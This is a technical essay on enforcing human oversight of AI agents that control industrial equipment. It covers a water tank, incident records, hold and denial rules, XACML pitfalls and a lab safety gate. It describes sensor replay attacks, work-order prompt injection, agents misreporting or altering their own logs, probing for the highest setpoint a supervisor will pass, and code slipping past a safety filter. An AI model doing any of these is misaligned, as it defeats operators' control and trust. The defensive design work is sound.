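A balance check compares the level with the flows, since water that enters the tank and doesn't leave must raise the level. At 10:10 on the day of the Texas City explosion, instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was false, but even by that figure, almost five times as much liquid was entering as leaving while the level reading fell. The operator had some reason to expect a fall, since in his experience liquid from the tower filled other equipment during a start-up. But the two flows were on separate screens, and the system didn't calculate a balance. CSB notes that Britain's safety regulator had already recommended balance summaries after a 1994 refinery explosion in Milford Haven.

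If the tank's level sensor stuck at 3.0 m while the real level rose to 4.2 m, it would miss 24 m³ of water. Comparing metered inflow with outflow would reveal the surplus if it built up quickly. With 200 m³/h flowing in and out and each meter off by up to 2%, this balance is uncertain by up to 8 m³/h. A surplus of 24 m³ would stand out within an hour, but over six hours it would be lost in an uncertainty of up to 48 m³. The balance also can't expose a stuck sensor while the level is steady, because a working sensor would show the same flat line. Plant staff should therefore ask when the sensor last followed a real change in level.

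### When someone falsifies the readings

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version recorded normal sensor signals and replayed them to the control system while it manipulated the valves, so the operators saw an ordinary process. Checks on age and quality are weak against such a replay because the plant's own servers may give the false values current time stamps and a status of Good.

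A balance check helps only if the attacker has not also falsified the flow readings. When the level and both flows pass through one PLC, whoever controls that PLC can make all three agree. At least one measurement should therefore reach the enforcement point by another path, for example from a level switch with its own cable. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses. For the tank, a technician could look at the water. This is slow, but the 14 minutes may be enough, and an attacker on the network cannot alter what the technician sees.

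Independent paths cost money, so few owners will duplicate every instrument. They can reasonably start with the measurements whose failure would let an agent cause the worst harm. On the tank, that measurement is the level.

### Confirming the effect after the action

The first trusted reading after the command renews the time available under the formula and shows whether the action worked. A reply from the PLC that the setpoint is now 320 m³/h proves only that the PLC received the number. The position sensor should then show the valve moving, and the flow meter should settle near 320 m³/h. If demand rises as the agent forecast, the outflow rises too and the level stays close to 3.0 m. If demand stays flat, the outflow meter shows it at once, and after about three minutes the level has risen by more than sensor error could explain.

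The expected values and deadlines should be on record before the command runs, because people otherwise tend to find an explanation for whatever they see. Under one emergency procedure at Three Mile Island, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the relief valve's drain pipe was a sign that the valve was open. A slight leak had kept the pipe near that temperature for some time, and the crew attributed the higher readings to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C).

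The Texas City operators twice saw a flow reading that did not match the valve's position. In the morning, the board operator closed the tower's outlet valve, but the meter still showed 4,300 barrels a day instead of zero. At 12:42 he began reopening the valve, but according to CSB, liquid did not start to flow until 12:59. Either mismatch was a good reason to stop filling the tower until someone explained it.

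If confirmation fails or never arrives, the state of the equipment is unknown. The agent should not just resend the command, because the first one may have worked and only the reply been lost. For the tank, it is safer for the PLC to return the setpoint to 200 m³/h and for an operator to check on a separate instrument that the inflow has fallen. CISA's guidance likewise advises owners to have failsafe mechanisms that return AI-enabled processes to conventional automation or manual control. Those mechanisms also need a confirming reading, since a valve that did not respond to the agent's command may not respond to the PLC's either.

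## Which records must exist before the action?

Before the step from 200 to 320 m³/h, the enforcement point should check a register of open incidents and the history of this agent and this equipment, because instruments show only the tank's current state. They would not show that the outlet pump stopped for no known reason this morning, or that the plant has refused the agent the same increase twice this week. The enforcement point also needs a working recorder, so that a record will exist even if the action goes wrong. The case for requiring all three is an engineering argument. The closest official guidance is voluntary, and US agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train and test AI agents.

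### Open incidents on the same unit

The register lists faults, trips and suspected intrusions that nobody has yet explained or repaired. It should include accidents as well as attacks. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* argues that unintentional incidents can be just as serious, and cites a 2008 Florida outage that affected about three million people.

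A suspected intrusion is the most damaging entry because it casts doubt on both telemetry and credentials. In August, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were exploring Siemens S7 controllers, a family of PLCs, with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). An owner who finds such a script doesn't know whether the intruder also copied the agent's key or can alter data on the network. A command with a valid signature may therefore not have come from the agent, and a reading of 3.0 m may not be the actual water level.

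An unexplained pump trip changes the calculation of the available time. Suppose the tank's outlet pump stopped at 10:40 for no known reason, an operator restarted it, and every reading at 12:01 is good. The pump may stop again, so the calculation has to assume that no water leaves the tank, which cuts the available time from 14 minutes to 5 minutes and 15 seconds. The PLC's automatic rule for missing readings, set to 12 minutes and 50 seconds, would act far too late. With a reading 10 seconds old and one minute needed to close the inlet, the PLC would have to start closing it after 4 minutes and 5 seconds.

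Each entry should state which evidence it puts in doubt, so that software can apply it without interpreting a technician's notes.

| Open entry | Evidence in doubt | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected intrusion | Network readings, the agent's key, approvals on screen | A technician at the tank, a phone call to the supervisor |
| Unexplained pump trip | The assumption that water keeps leaving | A shorter time limit, after which the inlet closes automatically |
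| Level sensor stuck last week | The level reading | A second sensor or a measuring tape |
| Alarm server restarted overnight | The empty alarm list | A test alarm |

If operators keep a shift log, technicians use maintenance software and the security team has its own tickets, the enforcement point has to search all three. It should also search for records of every device the tank depends on, because a search by exact name would have missed the valve permit on Piper Alpha.

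### The history of the agent and the equipment

Past events such as near misses, earlier denials and unfinished corrective actions still matter after the immediate problem is over. For example, if a repair to the tank's inlet valve is overdue, the valve may not close again after the agent opens it.

Earlier refusals must be on record so that the supervisor can tell when a new request continues a pattern. Suppose the plant refused the agent 320 m³/h on Monday and 300 on Tuesday, and the agent now asks for 280. That looks moderate on its own, but after two refusals it looks like a search for the highest value that will pass. This may be reasonable bargaining, or it may get around the supervisor's reason for refusing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* warns against letting a blocked request quietly become an instruction to find another route.

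It is less obvious which history belongs to "this agent". A vendor can replace the model behind tank agent 1 without changing the agent's name, and the old model's good record is then weak evidence about the new one. Bad records should still carry over until someone shows that their cause is gone. Agents that share a model and tools may also share faults, so the history that the enforcement point checks for tank 1 should include a near miss at tank 2.

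### Checking the recorder first

According to Industrial Cyber's *ISA’s MLM 38A document focuses on control system cyber incidents*, older control systems may not log setpoint changes at all, and their circular buffers may overwrite data. A circular buffer is a fixed amount of memory in which new entries replace the oldest. If it holds 10,000 entries and the plant writes five a second, each entry disappears after about 33 minutes. An investigator who arrives an hour after an incident would find no entries from the minutes before it.

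Databases guard against lost records with write-ahead logging, which also suits a plant. The enforcement point records what it is about to do, waits for the recorder to confirm that the entry is in permanent storage, and only then releases the command. If the system crashes, operators can tell from an entry without a result that the state of the equipment is unknown.

The recorder also needs free storage space and a synchronized clock, and it must not depend on equipment that the action could shut off. If an agent opened a breaker that powers the recorder's network switch, recording would stop at that moment.

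### The action record, field by field

Suppose that by the next day, staff have resolved the reports about the sensor and the trench crew, and the owner has issued a new authorization for the same hours. The agent repeats its request, and the supervisor approves it. The table shows what the action record should contain. No known law or standard requires this list for AI agents, though several fields follow Infosecurity Magazine's list and SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*.

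| Field | Entry for the tank | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 212, opened at 12:01:00 | Recorder |
| Agent | Tank agent 1, with its model version, instructions and tools | Plant's list of agents |
| Inputs | Demand forecast of 11:55 and two work orders, with retrieval times | Gateway that delivered them |
| Request | Inflow setpoint from 200 to 320 m³/h | Enforcement point |
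| Authorization | Number, delegator, limits, expiry at 12:10 | Authorization service |
| Approval | Supervisor's name, the screen as shown, "approve" at 12:03:10 | Approval software |
| State before | Level 3.0 m, both flows 200 m³/h, valve half open, remote mode, with times and quality codes | Server closest to the instruments |
| Past records | Version of the incident register, entries found | Enforcement point |
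| Decision | Allowed, under version 12 of the plant's rules | Enforcement point |
| Command | The exact message sent at 12:03:15, with its fingerprint | Enforcement point |
| Result | Setpoint read back, valve moved, inflow 319 m³/h at 12:04:30 | Controller and separate sensors |
| Later changes | Operator returned the setpoint to 200 m³/h at 13:20 | Operator screen |
| Explanation | "Demand is about to rise" | Agent, marked as a claim |

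A refused request needs the same record up to the decision. The record needs the version of the rules because the plant may have changed them by the time anyone investigates. The list of inputs lets an investigator find a sentence planted in a work order. An action under an operating envelope has no individual approval, so the approval field would name the envelope and the people who approved it.

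### Who writes the record, and who keeps it

The system that receives a command should log it, because agents have misreported their actions and altered the records of them. An old PLC may be unable to log the writes it receives, in which case the enforcement point logs the command and a flow meter shows its effect. Infosecurity Magazine adds that a policy layer, not the model's own reasoning, should decide whether to allow an action and record that decision.

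Neither the agent's account nor any engineer's session it works through should have permission to change or delete anything in the log. The joint guidance on event logging that NSA announced treats secure storage and log integrity as one of four key factors. One way to protect integrity is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so any later change breaks the sequence. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the logging system should regularly send the newest one to a second system under a different administrator.

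The agent's explanation is still worth keeping because it can show what the agent believed, which helps an investigator trace a false reading or a planted instruction. But the explanation is only a claim, so the measured result takes precedence if they differ. The text can also be dangerous to software that reads it. According to The National Law Review, US guidance from October 2026 advises treating monitored output as text that may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. If a plant uses a language model to summarize its logs, an explanation that includes "close this incident" might mislead that model just as a planted work order misleads the agent.

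### The October 2026 practices of NIST, NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly released a document called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's current term for AI, whatever its capability. A recent executive order told agencies to use it in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The ten practices build on NIST's general guidance for cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues.

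| Stage | Practices | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents only the access they need, through a monitored gateway; build fast ways to stop them; run drills; assess risks before starting |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define each agent's limits; monitor the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network; set decoys; test the monitors |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve tamper-resistant logs, including rejected actions; check similar agents; shut down the affected runs; revoke credentials |
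| Recover | 7 | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8–10 | Notify affected parties and, where the law requires it, the government; share near misses voluntarily; inform the public where appropriate |

The document defines an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implied, and they exist to limit the task or ensure human oversight. "Operator" here means whoever runs the agent, not the person in the control room. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

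One of the agencies' examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators in unauthorized ways. The tank agent would fit this example if it moved the inlet valve directly when its owner had allowed only setpoint changes, even if nobody had attacked the plant. In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. If the enforcement point had refused the valve command, the event might have been a near miss, depending on how likely the command was to succeed by another route.

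"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. When an attacker plants an instruction in a work order and the agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. Prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models therefore fall outside the definition of a control incident, although they may still cause a cybersecurity incident. Separating the two makes sense because, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out, different causes may need different investigations even when the visible result looks similar.

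TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot, and for a plant the criticism is justified. The tank overflows either way, and when the alarm sounds nobody knows who wrote the sentence in the work order. A line that a planner copied by accident fits neither category neatly. The plant's register should classify entries by what happened to the equipment and leave the cause open until someone establishes it. TechRadar also notes that the recommended monitoring omits identities and access tokens. The four layers also lack measurements of a physical process, which a plant would have to add.

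Before agents restart after an incident, the organization should complete these checks, according to The National Law Review.

- Rebuild from verified copies of the model, its surrounding software and its tool settings.
- Patch or report every vulnerability the agent exploited.
- Confirm that monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.
- Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.
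- Document the decision to resume and the remaining risk, and prepare a report on the incident.

If the incident happened during training, recovery must also avoid reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect. The Vanguard USA adds that runs should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies would let AI systems attack the controls in tests only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A plant following this advice would replay the incident on a simulator or a disconnected test controller.

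The document is voluntary and is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to organizations that deploy them, but a waterworks doesn't have the model's weights and can't rebuild them. In the National Law Review, lawyers who advise on such questions predict that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, but no court has to follow that prediction.

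### Gaps in logging and forensics

NIST also published a report on a 14 May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, the report finds that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behavior and unauthorized agent actions. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach other services. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues in a workshop abstract (NIST, 2026) that every phase of traditional incident response needs rethinking when the asset under attack is an autonomous agent.

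Investigators also struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. A plant can usually repeat a test on a faulty valve, but an agent asked the same question again may give a sensible answer that doesn't help explain its original one. The inputs and settings in the action record help investigators narrow down the cause even when a rerun doesn't reproduce the incident.

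The model provider, a cloud host or a reseller may hold some of those details. Workshop participants called for contracts with audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to provide evidence. An owner should settle these terms before connecting the agent, since a vendor has little incentive to volunteer its logs after its product has caused damage.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its incident response guidance, possibly with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would be more relevant to the tank agent's likely failures. NIST may also revise its log management guidance, but it has set no deadlines.

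### What a clean record is worth

An empty incident register may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody wrote it down. Control Global notes that organizations have disclosed very few control system cyber incidents of any kind. Suppose the tank agent has made 60 setpoint changes without a recorded near miss. If 5% of changes caused a near miss and staff recorded every one, about one agent in 20 would still have a clean record. If staff recorded only a fifth of near misses, a clean record would be just as likely at a true rate of 25%.

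The plant can check its reporting against automatic counts. If the enforcement point has refused 25 commands in a month and the register contains no near misses, someone should be able to show that they reviewed the refusals and explain why they dismissed them.

Some breach reports also arrive late. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, according to TechRadar. Many organizations delete logs after 90 days, so the evidence can be gone before the victim learns of the breach.

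Keeping detailed logs for longer creates risks. An attacker who obtains the action records can learn which values the plant accepts, which it refuses and when crews are away. Prompts and tool records may also contain personal data or trade secrets, and MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between preserving such records and protecting the information in them. The plant can keep the full text in a restricted archive and put only its fingerprint in the action record. The fingerprint later proves that nobody altered the text, provided the archive keeps the text for as long as the plant keeps the record.

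### How to close an incident

Suppose a site with 12 units opens four incidents a month and closes three. After two years it has 24 open incidents, an average of two per unit. If each open incident blocks every action on its unit, the agents can do almost nothing, and the staff will soon look for a way to switch the check off. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that poor visibility into an AI incident's scope could lead to excessive system-wide suspension. Each incident therefore needs a defined way to end. The procedure below is an engineering proposal.

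1. The entry names the evidence in doubt and the actions that depend on it, so that unrelated work can continue.
2. One person owns the entry and reviews it by a set date. The date forces a decision but never closes the entry automatically, because an unexplained trip doesn't become safe by getting old.
3. The owner establishes and repairs the cause, or finds other evidence to replace what is in doubt.
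4. Someone tests the repair against the original fault.
5. A qualified person who did not carry out the repair closes the entry and records any remaining risk. The agent has no right to close entries.

A test of Three Mile Island's new indicator light, with the relief valve held open and the valve's power off, would have shown that the light could suggest the valve was shut when it was open. After cleaning the tank's stuck sensor, a technician could compare its reading with a measuring tape before and after raising the water by 30 cm. If both readings are within the allowed 0.1 m of the tape measurements, the supervisor can close the entry. Closing it removes only one reason for the hold, so the held request must pass every other check again.

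If two weeks of investigation don't explain why the outlet pump tripped, the owner can reasonably accept the risk, provided every calculation assumes the pump will stop. The PLC would then close the inlet after 4 minutes and 5 seconds without a trusted reading. The agent could work again within these tighter limits, but another trip would reopen the entry.

A suspected intrusion takes more work to close. The owner has to replace the agent's key, compare the PLC's program with the approved copy and check the readings against an instrument outside the network. Authorizations and approvals issued during the suspected intrusion should lapse, because the intruder may have created them. If the agent itself caused the incident, TechRadar advises treating the vendor's assurance that the model is fixed as only a first step. The owner should then replay the incident against the plant's own detection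 and review every permission before turning the agent back on.

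## Which missing evidence means a hold, and which a denial?

When the tank agent requests 320 m³/h and some evidence is missing, the enforcement point does not send the command. It must then either hold the request until the missing evidence arrives or deny it.

A held request may still run later, when the plant has changed. Denying a request may block a command the plant needed, and an agent that still has the same goal will probably submit it again, so a tired supervisor may have to review the same request several times.

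### The rule and its reasons

A hold is appropriate when someone other than the agent can soon supply the missing evidence. If the supervisor has not answered yet, or a reading is too old, the request may be sound and the evidence may arrive within minutes.

Denial is appropriate when a request is outside the agent's authority, because waiting won't give the agent that authority. The owner can extend the authorization, but should decide whether to do so while no command is queued to run on their approval. Denial is also appropriate when evidence is contradictory or altered. Another record would not explain why two grants differ, and someone who changed one record may have changed others. Complete evidence can also justify a denial by showing that an action is unsafe, as it would if the tank stood at 4.3 m.

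The table applies this rule to the four kinds of evidence. It is a reasoned proposal, and no known law or standard prescribes it for AI agents. An asterisk marks an outcome also found in a source discussed below, though none of those sources is binding.

| Condition | Authorization | Approval | Telemetry | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Denial*: nobody gave the agent this power | Hold*: the supervisor can still decide | Hold*: the sensor may recover, or a technician can measure | Hold: an unreachable register may contain an open incident |
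| Expired | Denial*: the delegator set an end and must decide again | Hold*: the operator now on duty can decide | Hold: a new reading takes seconds | Hold: the plant can load the current register |
| Out of scope | Denial*: the agent may not do this | Denial: the supervisor approved a different command | Hold: the right instrument may be available | Hold: a wider search can include the outlet pump |
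| Contradictory | Denial: two grants with different limits leave no clear limit | Denial: one of two approvers refused | Hold: a technician can find the faulty sensor | Denial: someone may have closed the entry improperly |
| Unverifiable | Hold: the service that checks signatures may come back | Hold: a phone call can confirm who pressed the button | Hold: a separate instrument can confirm the value | Hold: the entry's owner can confirm it |

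"Unverifiable" means the enforcement point cannot complete a check, for instance because the signature service is offline. If the check runs and the signature is wrong, the record counts as altered and the enforcement point denies the request.

Conflicting sensor readings are the only contradiction in the table that leads to a hold. Sensors often fail without tampering, and a technician with a measuring tape can find the faulty one in minutes. Logs also conflict for innocent reasons, such as when a technician closes an incident in one system and forgets the other. Conflicting logs still lead to a denial, because an improperly closed incident can hide an intruder. If the denial was a mistake, a new request is needed once staff have corrected the log.

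Das's Internet-Draft, the source here closest to a plant setting, denies a command in almost every case, including when authority is missing or expired, a permit is missing, or a second approver is absent. Only a command with a value outside the permitted range may go to a person instead. This is simpler than the table because no commands wait in a queue, and a plant that cannot staff the rules for holds given below should do the same.

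*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, includes an outcome between allowing an action and denying it. When an action needs approval, the software stops the run before the action has any effect and saves the state of the work until a person decides.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer scheme from insurance, with seven outcomes. If required facts are missing, the software lists them. If an approver lacks the necessary rank, it passes the case to someone who has it, and if it is unclear which version of the rules applies, it pauses. It denies only actions that nobody is allowed to take. A plant can adopt the rule about rank by treating an unqualified person's approval as missing, so that a qualified person can still decide.

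Bhadane and colleagues also let reversible work continue under observation when some doubt remains. The table omits this option because a high-impact action can do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, resetting the tank's setpoint to 200 m³/h would not recover water that had already spilled.

### How XACML treats missing information

Programmers faced the same problem long before AI agents, when they wrote rules about who may open a file. XACML 3.0, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, separates the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it. The decision has four possible values. Permit and Deny mean what they normally do. NotApplicable means that no rule covers the request. Indeterminate means that the deciding component could not evaluate the request, for example because the network failed or an attribute was missing. (An attribute is a fact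 that a rule refers to, such as the tank's level.)

The standard does not define what the basic version of the enforcing component does with an Indeterminate result, so the owner has to choose. A deny-biased component lets a request through only on Permit, while a permit-biased one lets it through on any result except Deny, so a failed network connection could release the tank agent's command. Only the deny-biased version suits a plant. It may still resubmit the request with more information, and an Indeterminate result can list the missing attributes, so a temporary refusal with that list is very close to a hold.

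XACML's default treatment of missing attributes can allow a command that should be held or denied. Suppose one rule permits the tank agent's command and another denies it if the register shows an open intrusion. If the register is offline, XACML by default treats the missing attribute as an empty collection, not as an error. The denying rule finds no intrusion in the empty collection, so it does not apply. The permitting rule does apply, so the command goes through and the water level rises.

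To prevent this, the rule's author has to set the MustBePresent option to true. The denying rule then returns Indeterminate, and the whole decision is also Indeterminate under the deny-overrides setting. OASIS warns of the same error in a rule that grants access unless the person is a credit risk, because the person gets in if the risk data is unavailable.

Another setting, deny-unless-permit, turns every result other than Permit into Deny, but the software checks the rules one at a time and stops at the first Permit. If engineers write a separate permitting rule for each of the four kinds of evidence, a valid approval alone releases the command, even if another rule would return Deny. Deny-overrides has a milder version of this fault. Any Deny blocks the command, but a Permit from one permitting rule still outweighs an Indeterminate from another.

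The engineers should therefore put all the conditions into one permitting rule. When every condition in a group must match, XACML gives a false condition priority over a missing one. A request for 340 m³/h without an approval then fails at once, and the supervisor doesn't have to consider a command that could never run. If no condition is false but some are missing, the result is Indeterminate and the plant can hold the request. Deny-unless-permit would deny both kinds of request, so it fits only a plant that denies every incomplete request.

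For an old reading to lead to a hold, the software that gathers the evidence has to discard it before the evaluation. XACML allows an attribute to be listed as missing only if the original request did not contain it, so that repeated submissions eventually produce a final answer. A reading that is 15 minutes old is still present, so a rule about its age fails and the result looks like a denial.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML that isn't tied to XACML's file format, keeps the four results and the deny-unless-permit setting, so engineers who use it will have to make the same choices.

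### The decision as pseudocode

The code below combines the table with the rules for a hold. It is a sketch, not tested software.

```
decide(request, expiry):
    faults = check_all_evidence(request)    # reads the original records
    if any fault calls for denial:   return DENY with reasons
    if now >= expiry:                return DENY, "time is up"
    if any fault calls for a hold:   return HOLD with missing items,

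named person, expiry
    return ALLOW, once

new request arrives:    decide(request, now + time limit)
new evidence arrives:   if it did not come from the agent:
                            decide(same request, same expiry)
expiry passes:          DENY
error or timeout:       send no command
```

The check for denials comes before the check for holds, for the reason given above. New evidence never extends the expiry, because a request could then stay open for days while one item after another went out of date.

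### Rules for a hold

Each hold names one person who can resolve it, such as the supervisor for an approval or an instrument technician for a sensor. A hold addressed to "the control room" might not be anyone's responsibility. If the named person's shift ends before they resolve the hold, they hand it to a named successor or it lapses.

Every hold has a time limit, and the request is denied when it runs out. Das likewise rules out letting a timeout trigger any equipment movement. The hold should end no later than the authorization does, and often earlier. On the tank's approval screen, for example, the supervisor has until 12:06 to decide, although the authorization runs until 12:10.

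*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint by the developer of an authorization system for software agents, reports 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, all of which ended in a denial or a deferral. In a plant, deferring a request again after it times out isn't good enough, because old requests would accumulate. If an agent submits a command every 2 minutes and each one waits 30 minutes, 15 are waiting at any time. The enforcement point should hold only one request per setpoint, because releasing two in the wrong order would leave the tank at the outdated value.

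The agent must not supply the missing evidence. It may report that a new reading is available, but the enforcement point has to fetch the reading itself. Sources differ on how much further to restrict the agent. Das lets an agent propose an action that needs a second party's check, but advises against making an agent the only checker of a physical action outside the approved envelope. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) bars agents from even starting an approval by several people. A workable compromise for the tank is to let the agent submit its request and have the enforcement point start the approval. The agent then can't choose whom to ask, or learn which supervisor agrees fastest.

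When the missing item arrives, the enforcement point checks all the evidence again. If the supervisor approves at 12:05, the level reading from 12:00:58 is four minutes old. Software should collect slow evidence first and read the instruments last. Otherwise, one item may keep expiring while the software waits for another.

A condition that changes and then changes back also needs care. Suppose a technician switches the valve to manual at 12:02 and back to remote at 12:04. The mode is the same as when the supervisor approved the action, but the technician may have moved the valve in between. Bhadane and colleagues' software does not revive an old decision when an earlier value returns, because its log still contains the change. In a scripted replay of 42 insurance cases, the software found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 actions and compensated for the other, which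 had already taken effect. The researchers compared it with a system designed never to recheck approvals, so the replay shows only that the software works as specified. Two of the four authors also use a vendor's email address.

It is less clear how much to tell the agent about a hold. XACML can list acceptable values for a missing attribute, which helps both honest programs and attackers. OASIS cautions that unlimited requests could let an adversary exploit even yes-or-no answers. But the agents on Joo and Kim's air-handling plant learned from refusals which setpoint they could use, and an agent that learns nothing may only repeat the same request. The enforcement point can reasonably tell the agent which item is missing, send the details to the responsible person, and limit the number of requests.

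The owner should test the hold before relying on it. Engineers can approve one command and refuse another on a test controller. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends simulating approvals and refusals automatically. Engineers can also disconnect the incident register and let a hold expire.

### Five requests at the tank

In each case below, the agent's request arrives at 12:01 and the authorization allows 200 to 320 m³/h until 12:10. The only fault in the evidence is the one named in the first column.

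| Case | What the enforcement point finds | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything present | Approval at 12:03:10, a level of 3.0 m read 10 seconds ago, no relevant open incident | Allowed once | The command goes out, and separate sensors confirm the effect |
| Approval missing | No answer from the supervisor | Hold until 12:06 | The supervisor decides, or the request ends in denial |
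| Reading 15 minutes old | A level of 3.0 m read at 11:46 | Hold until 12:06 | The enforcement point asks for a live reading |
| Value outside the authorization | A request for 340 m³/h | Denial | The delegator may issue a new authorization, and the agent must ask again |
| Open intrusion incident | An unknown script that has contacted the tank's PLC | Denial | Security staff investigate, and other held requests on the unit end too |

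The old reading justifies a hold only if a live reading is available. If the enforcement point receives only the 15-minute exports, an immediate denial is more accurate, because those exports can never pass the age check for this step. A live reading of 3.0 m would allow the request to go ahead, but one of 4.3 m would turn the hold into a denial.

The enforcement point should refuse the whole request for 340 m³/h and let the agent submit a different one. Reducing the request to the permitted 320 would create a command that nobody proposed or approved. This might be harmless on the tank, but other processes depend on several values together. If an agent raises the fuel and the air of a burner and the software cuts back only the air, the mixture may contain too much fuel.

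In the last case, all the other evidence looks good, but an intruder may have produced it. Nobody can settle that by 12:10, so a hold would serve no purpose. Other open incidents are less serious. After last week's report of a stuck level sensor, for example, only the level is in doubt, so the enforcement point can hold the request until a technician confirms the level with a second instrument.

### Where the refusal must happen

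The refusal has to come at the enforcement point, the last software before the equipment, because a correct decision has no effect if a command can reach the valve without it. By Das's test, a component that someone can skip doesn't qualify as an enforcement point. Checks nearer to the agent are still useful as long as none of them can override a later refusal. *Decentralized Granular Access Control* describes five layers of checks, any of which can refuse.

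Many old controllers can't take part in such a check, because a Modbus message has no field for an authorization. The owner can keep the PLC and enforce the check at the gateway that translates the agent's request into a Modbus write, provided that no other computer can write to the same registers. The gateway should allow only the message types and registers it needs. Modbus has several kinds of write messages, so a filter that blocks only the best-known ones lets the others through.

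Das requires the owner to close each raw Modbus path to the same registers or list it as a known exception. The table also applies this idea to the tank's other routes, as an engineering suggestion.

| Route to the inlet valve | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Agent's gateway | Enforcement point |
| Direct Modbus connection from another computer | Closed by a firewall or a separate cable |
| Engineer's logged-in laptop | Closed to the agent, which runs on another machine under its own account |
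| Vendor's remote access | Closed, and opened only for a named job |
| Operator screen | Listed, because people need it for manual control |
| Work order for a technician | Listed, with a call to the control room before anyone turns the valve |

Each listed route needs an owner, a reason and a review date, or the list soon becomes a record of neglected problems. Das would pilot the new check on one gateway and leave the existing operator screen unchanged. Staff would count the writes the check refuses and measure the delay it adds, then extend it zone by zone.

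Even a dedicated gate needs independent testing. Fatmi reports that all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. The same preprint reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which by its definition means that 7 in 10,000 execution attempts ran without a valid authorization. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but a plant owner should want to know exactly what ran.

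The added delay is rarely a problem for an agent's setpoint changes. Das estimates it at 1 to 5 milliseconds. Fatmi measured a prototype on one workstation, where a decision typically took 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took no more than 9.61. After the step to 320 m³/h, the tank level rises 0.1 m a minute, or about a sixtieth of a millimeter in 10 milliseconds. These delays exclude the time to fetch a slow sensor's reading or to reach the supervisor.

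### A gate in a trapped-ion laboratory

A physics laboratory has built a system that works much like the proposed rule. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that runs experiments in which electric fields trap single charged atoms and lasers cool and measure them. The agent writes its own control programs, and a wrong command could damage the apparatus. Every call from the agent goes through a filter, which handles a new program in four steps.

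1. The filter scans the program for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the host computer.
2. It runs the program on a simulated copy of the equipment and records every hardware operation.
3. It compares each operation with the limits that a human operator has set for that device.
4. If everything passes, it issues a permission that is valid once and only for that exact call.

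If a value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the call. If the operator has not set limits for a device, or the simulation can't be reached, the filter blocks the call and refers it to someone who can resolve the question. Sensitive operations, mainly those that could do irreversible damage, always need a person's permission.

Wang and colleagues attacked their own filter with 1,932 programs and about 250 further tests. It rejected every intended action beyond a configured limit, and it approved all 631 ordinary calibration programs in a control set. Strict checks don't have to obstruct legitimate work when the limits are known and fixed.

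The researchers also found that cleverly written code could get past the scan for forbidden constructs, and that the simulation did not reproduce every feature of the devices. A separate tool that scans files could run a program before the filter had reviewed it, and a plant has to close or list this kind of bypass.

A more serious weakness for a plant is that the filter stores its approval of any program that passes and skips the simulation if the agent submits an identical copy. The approval doesn't expire, so if the operator later tightens a limit, an old program can still run until the operator deletes its approval by hand. On the tank, an identical command can carry a very different risk, because 320 m³/h is acceptable at 3.0 m and dangerous at 4.3 m. A plant that copied this shortcut would lose the fresh check that makes a hold safe.

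The single-use permission and the referral of open questions to a person carry over well to a plant. The simulation is harder to transfer because it assumes one fixed result for every measurement made during an experiment. If a program's actions depend on measurements, the simulation tests only one of its possible paths, and industrial control logic depends on measurements almost everywhere. The filter also checks whether each device stays within its limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. A plant would also need a simulator that models its equipment as accurately as the laboratory's simulator models the laboratory.

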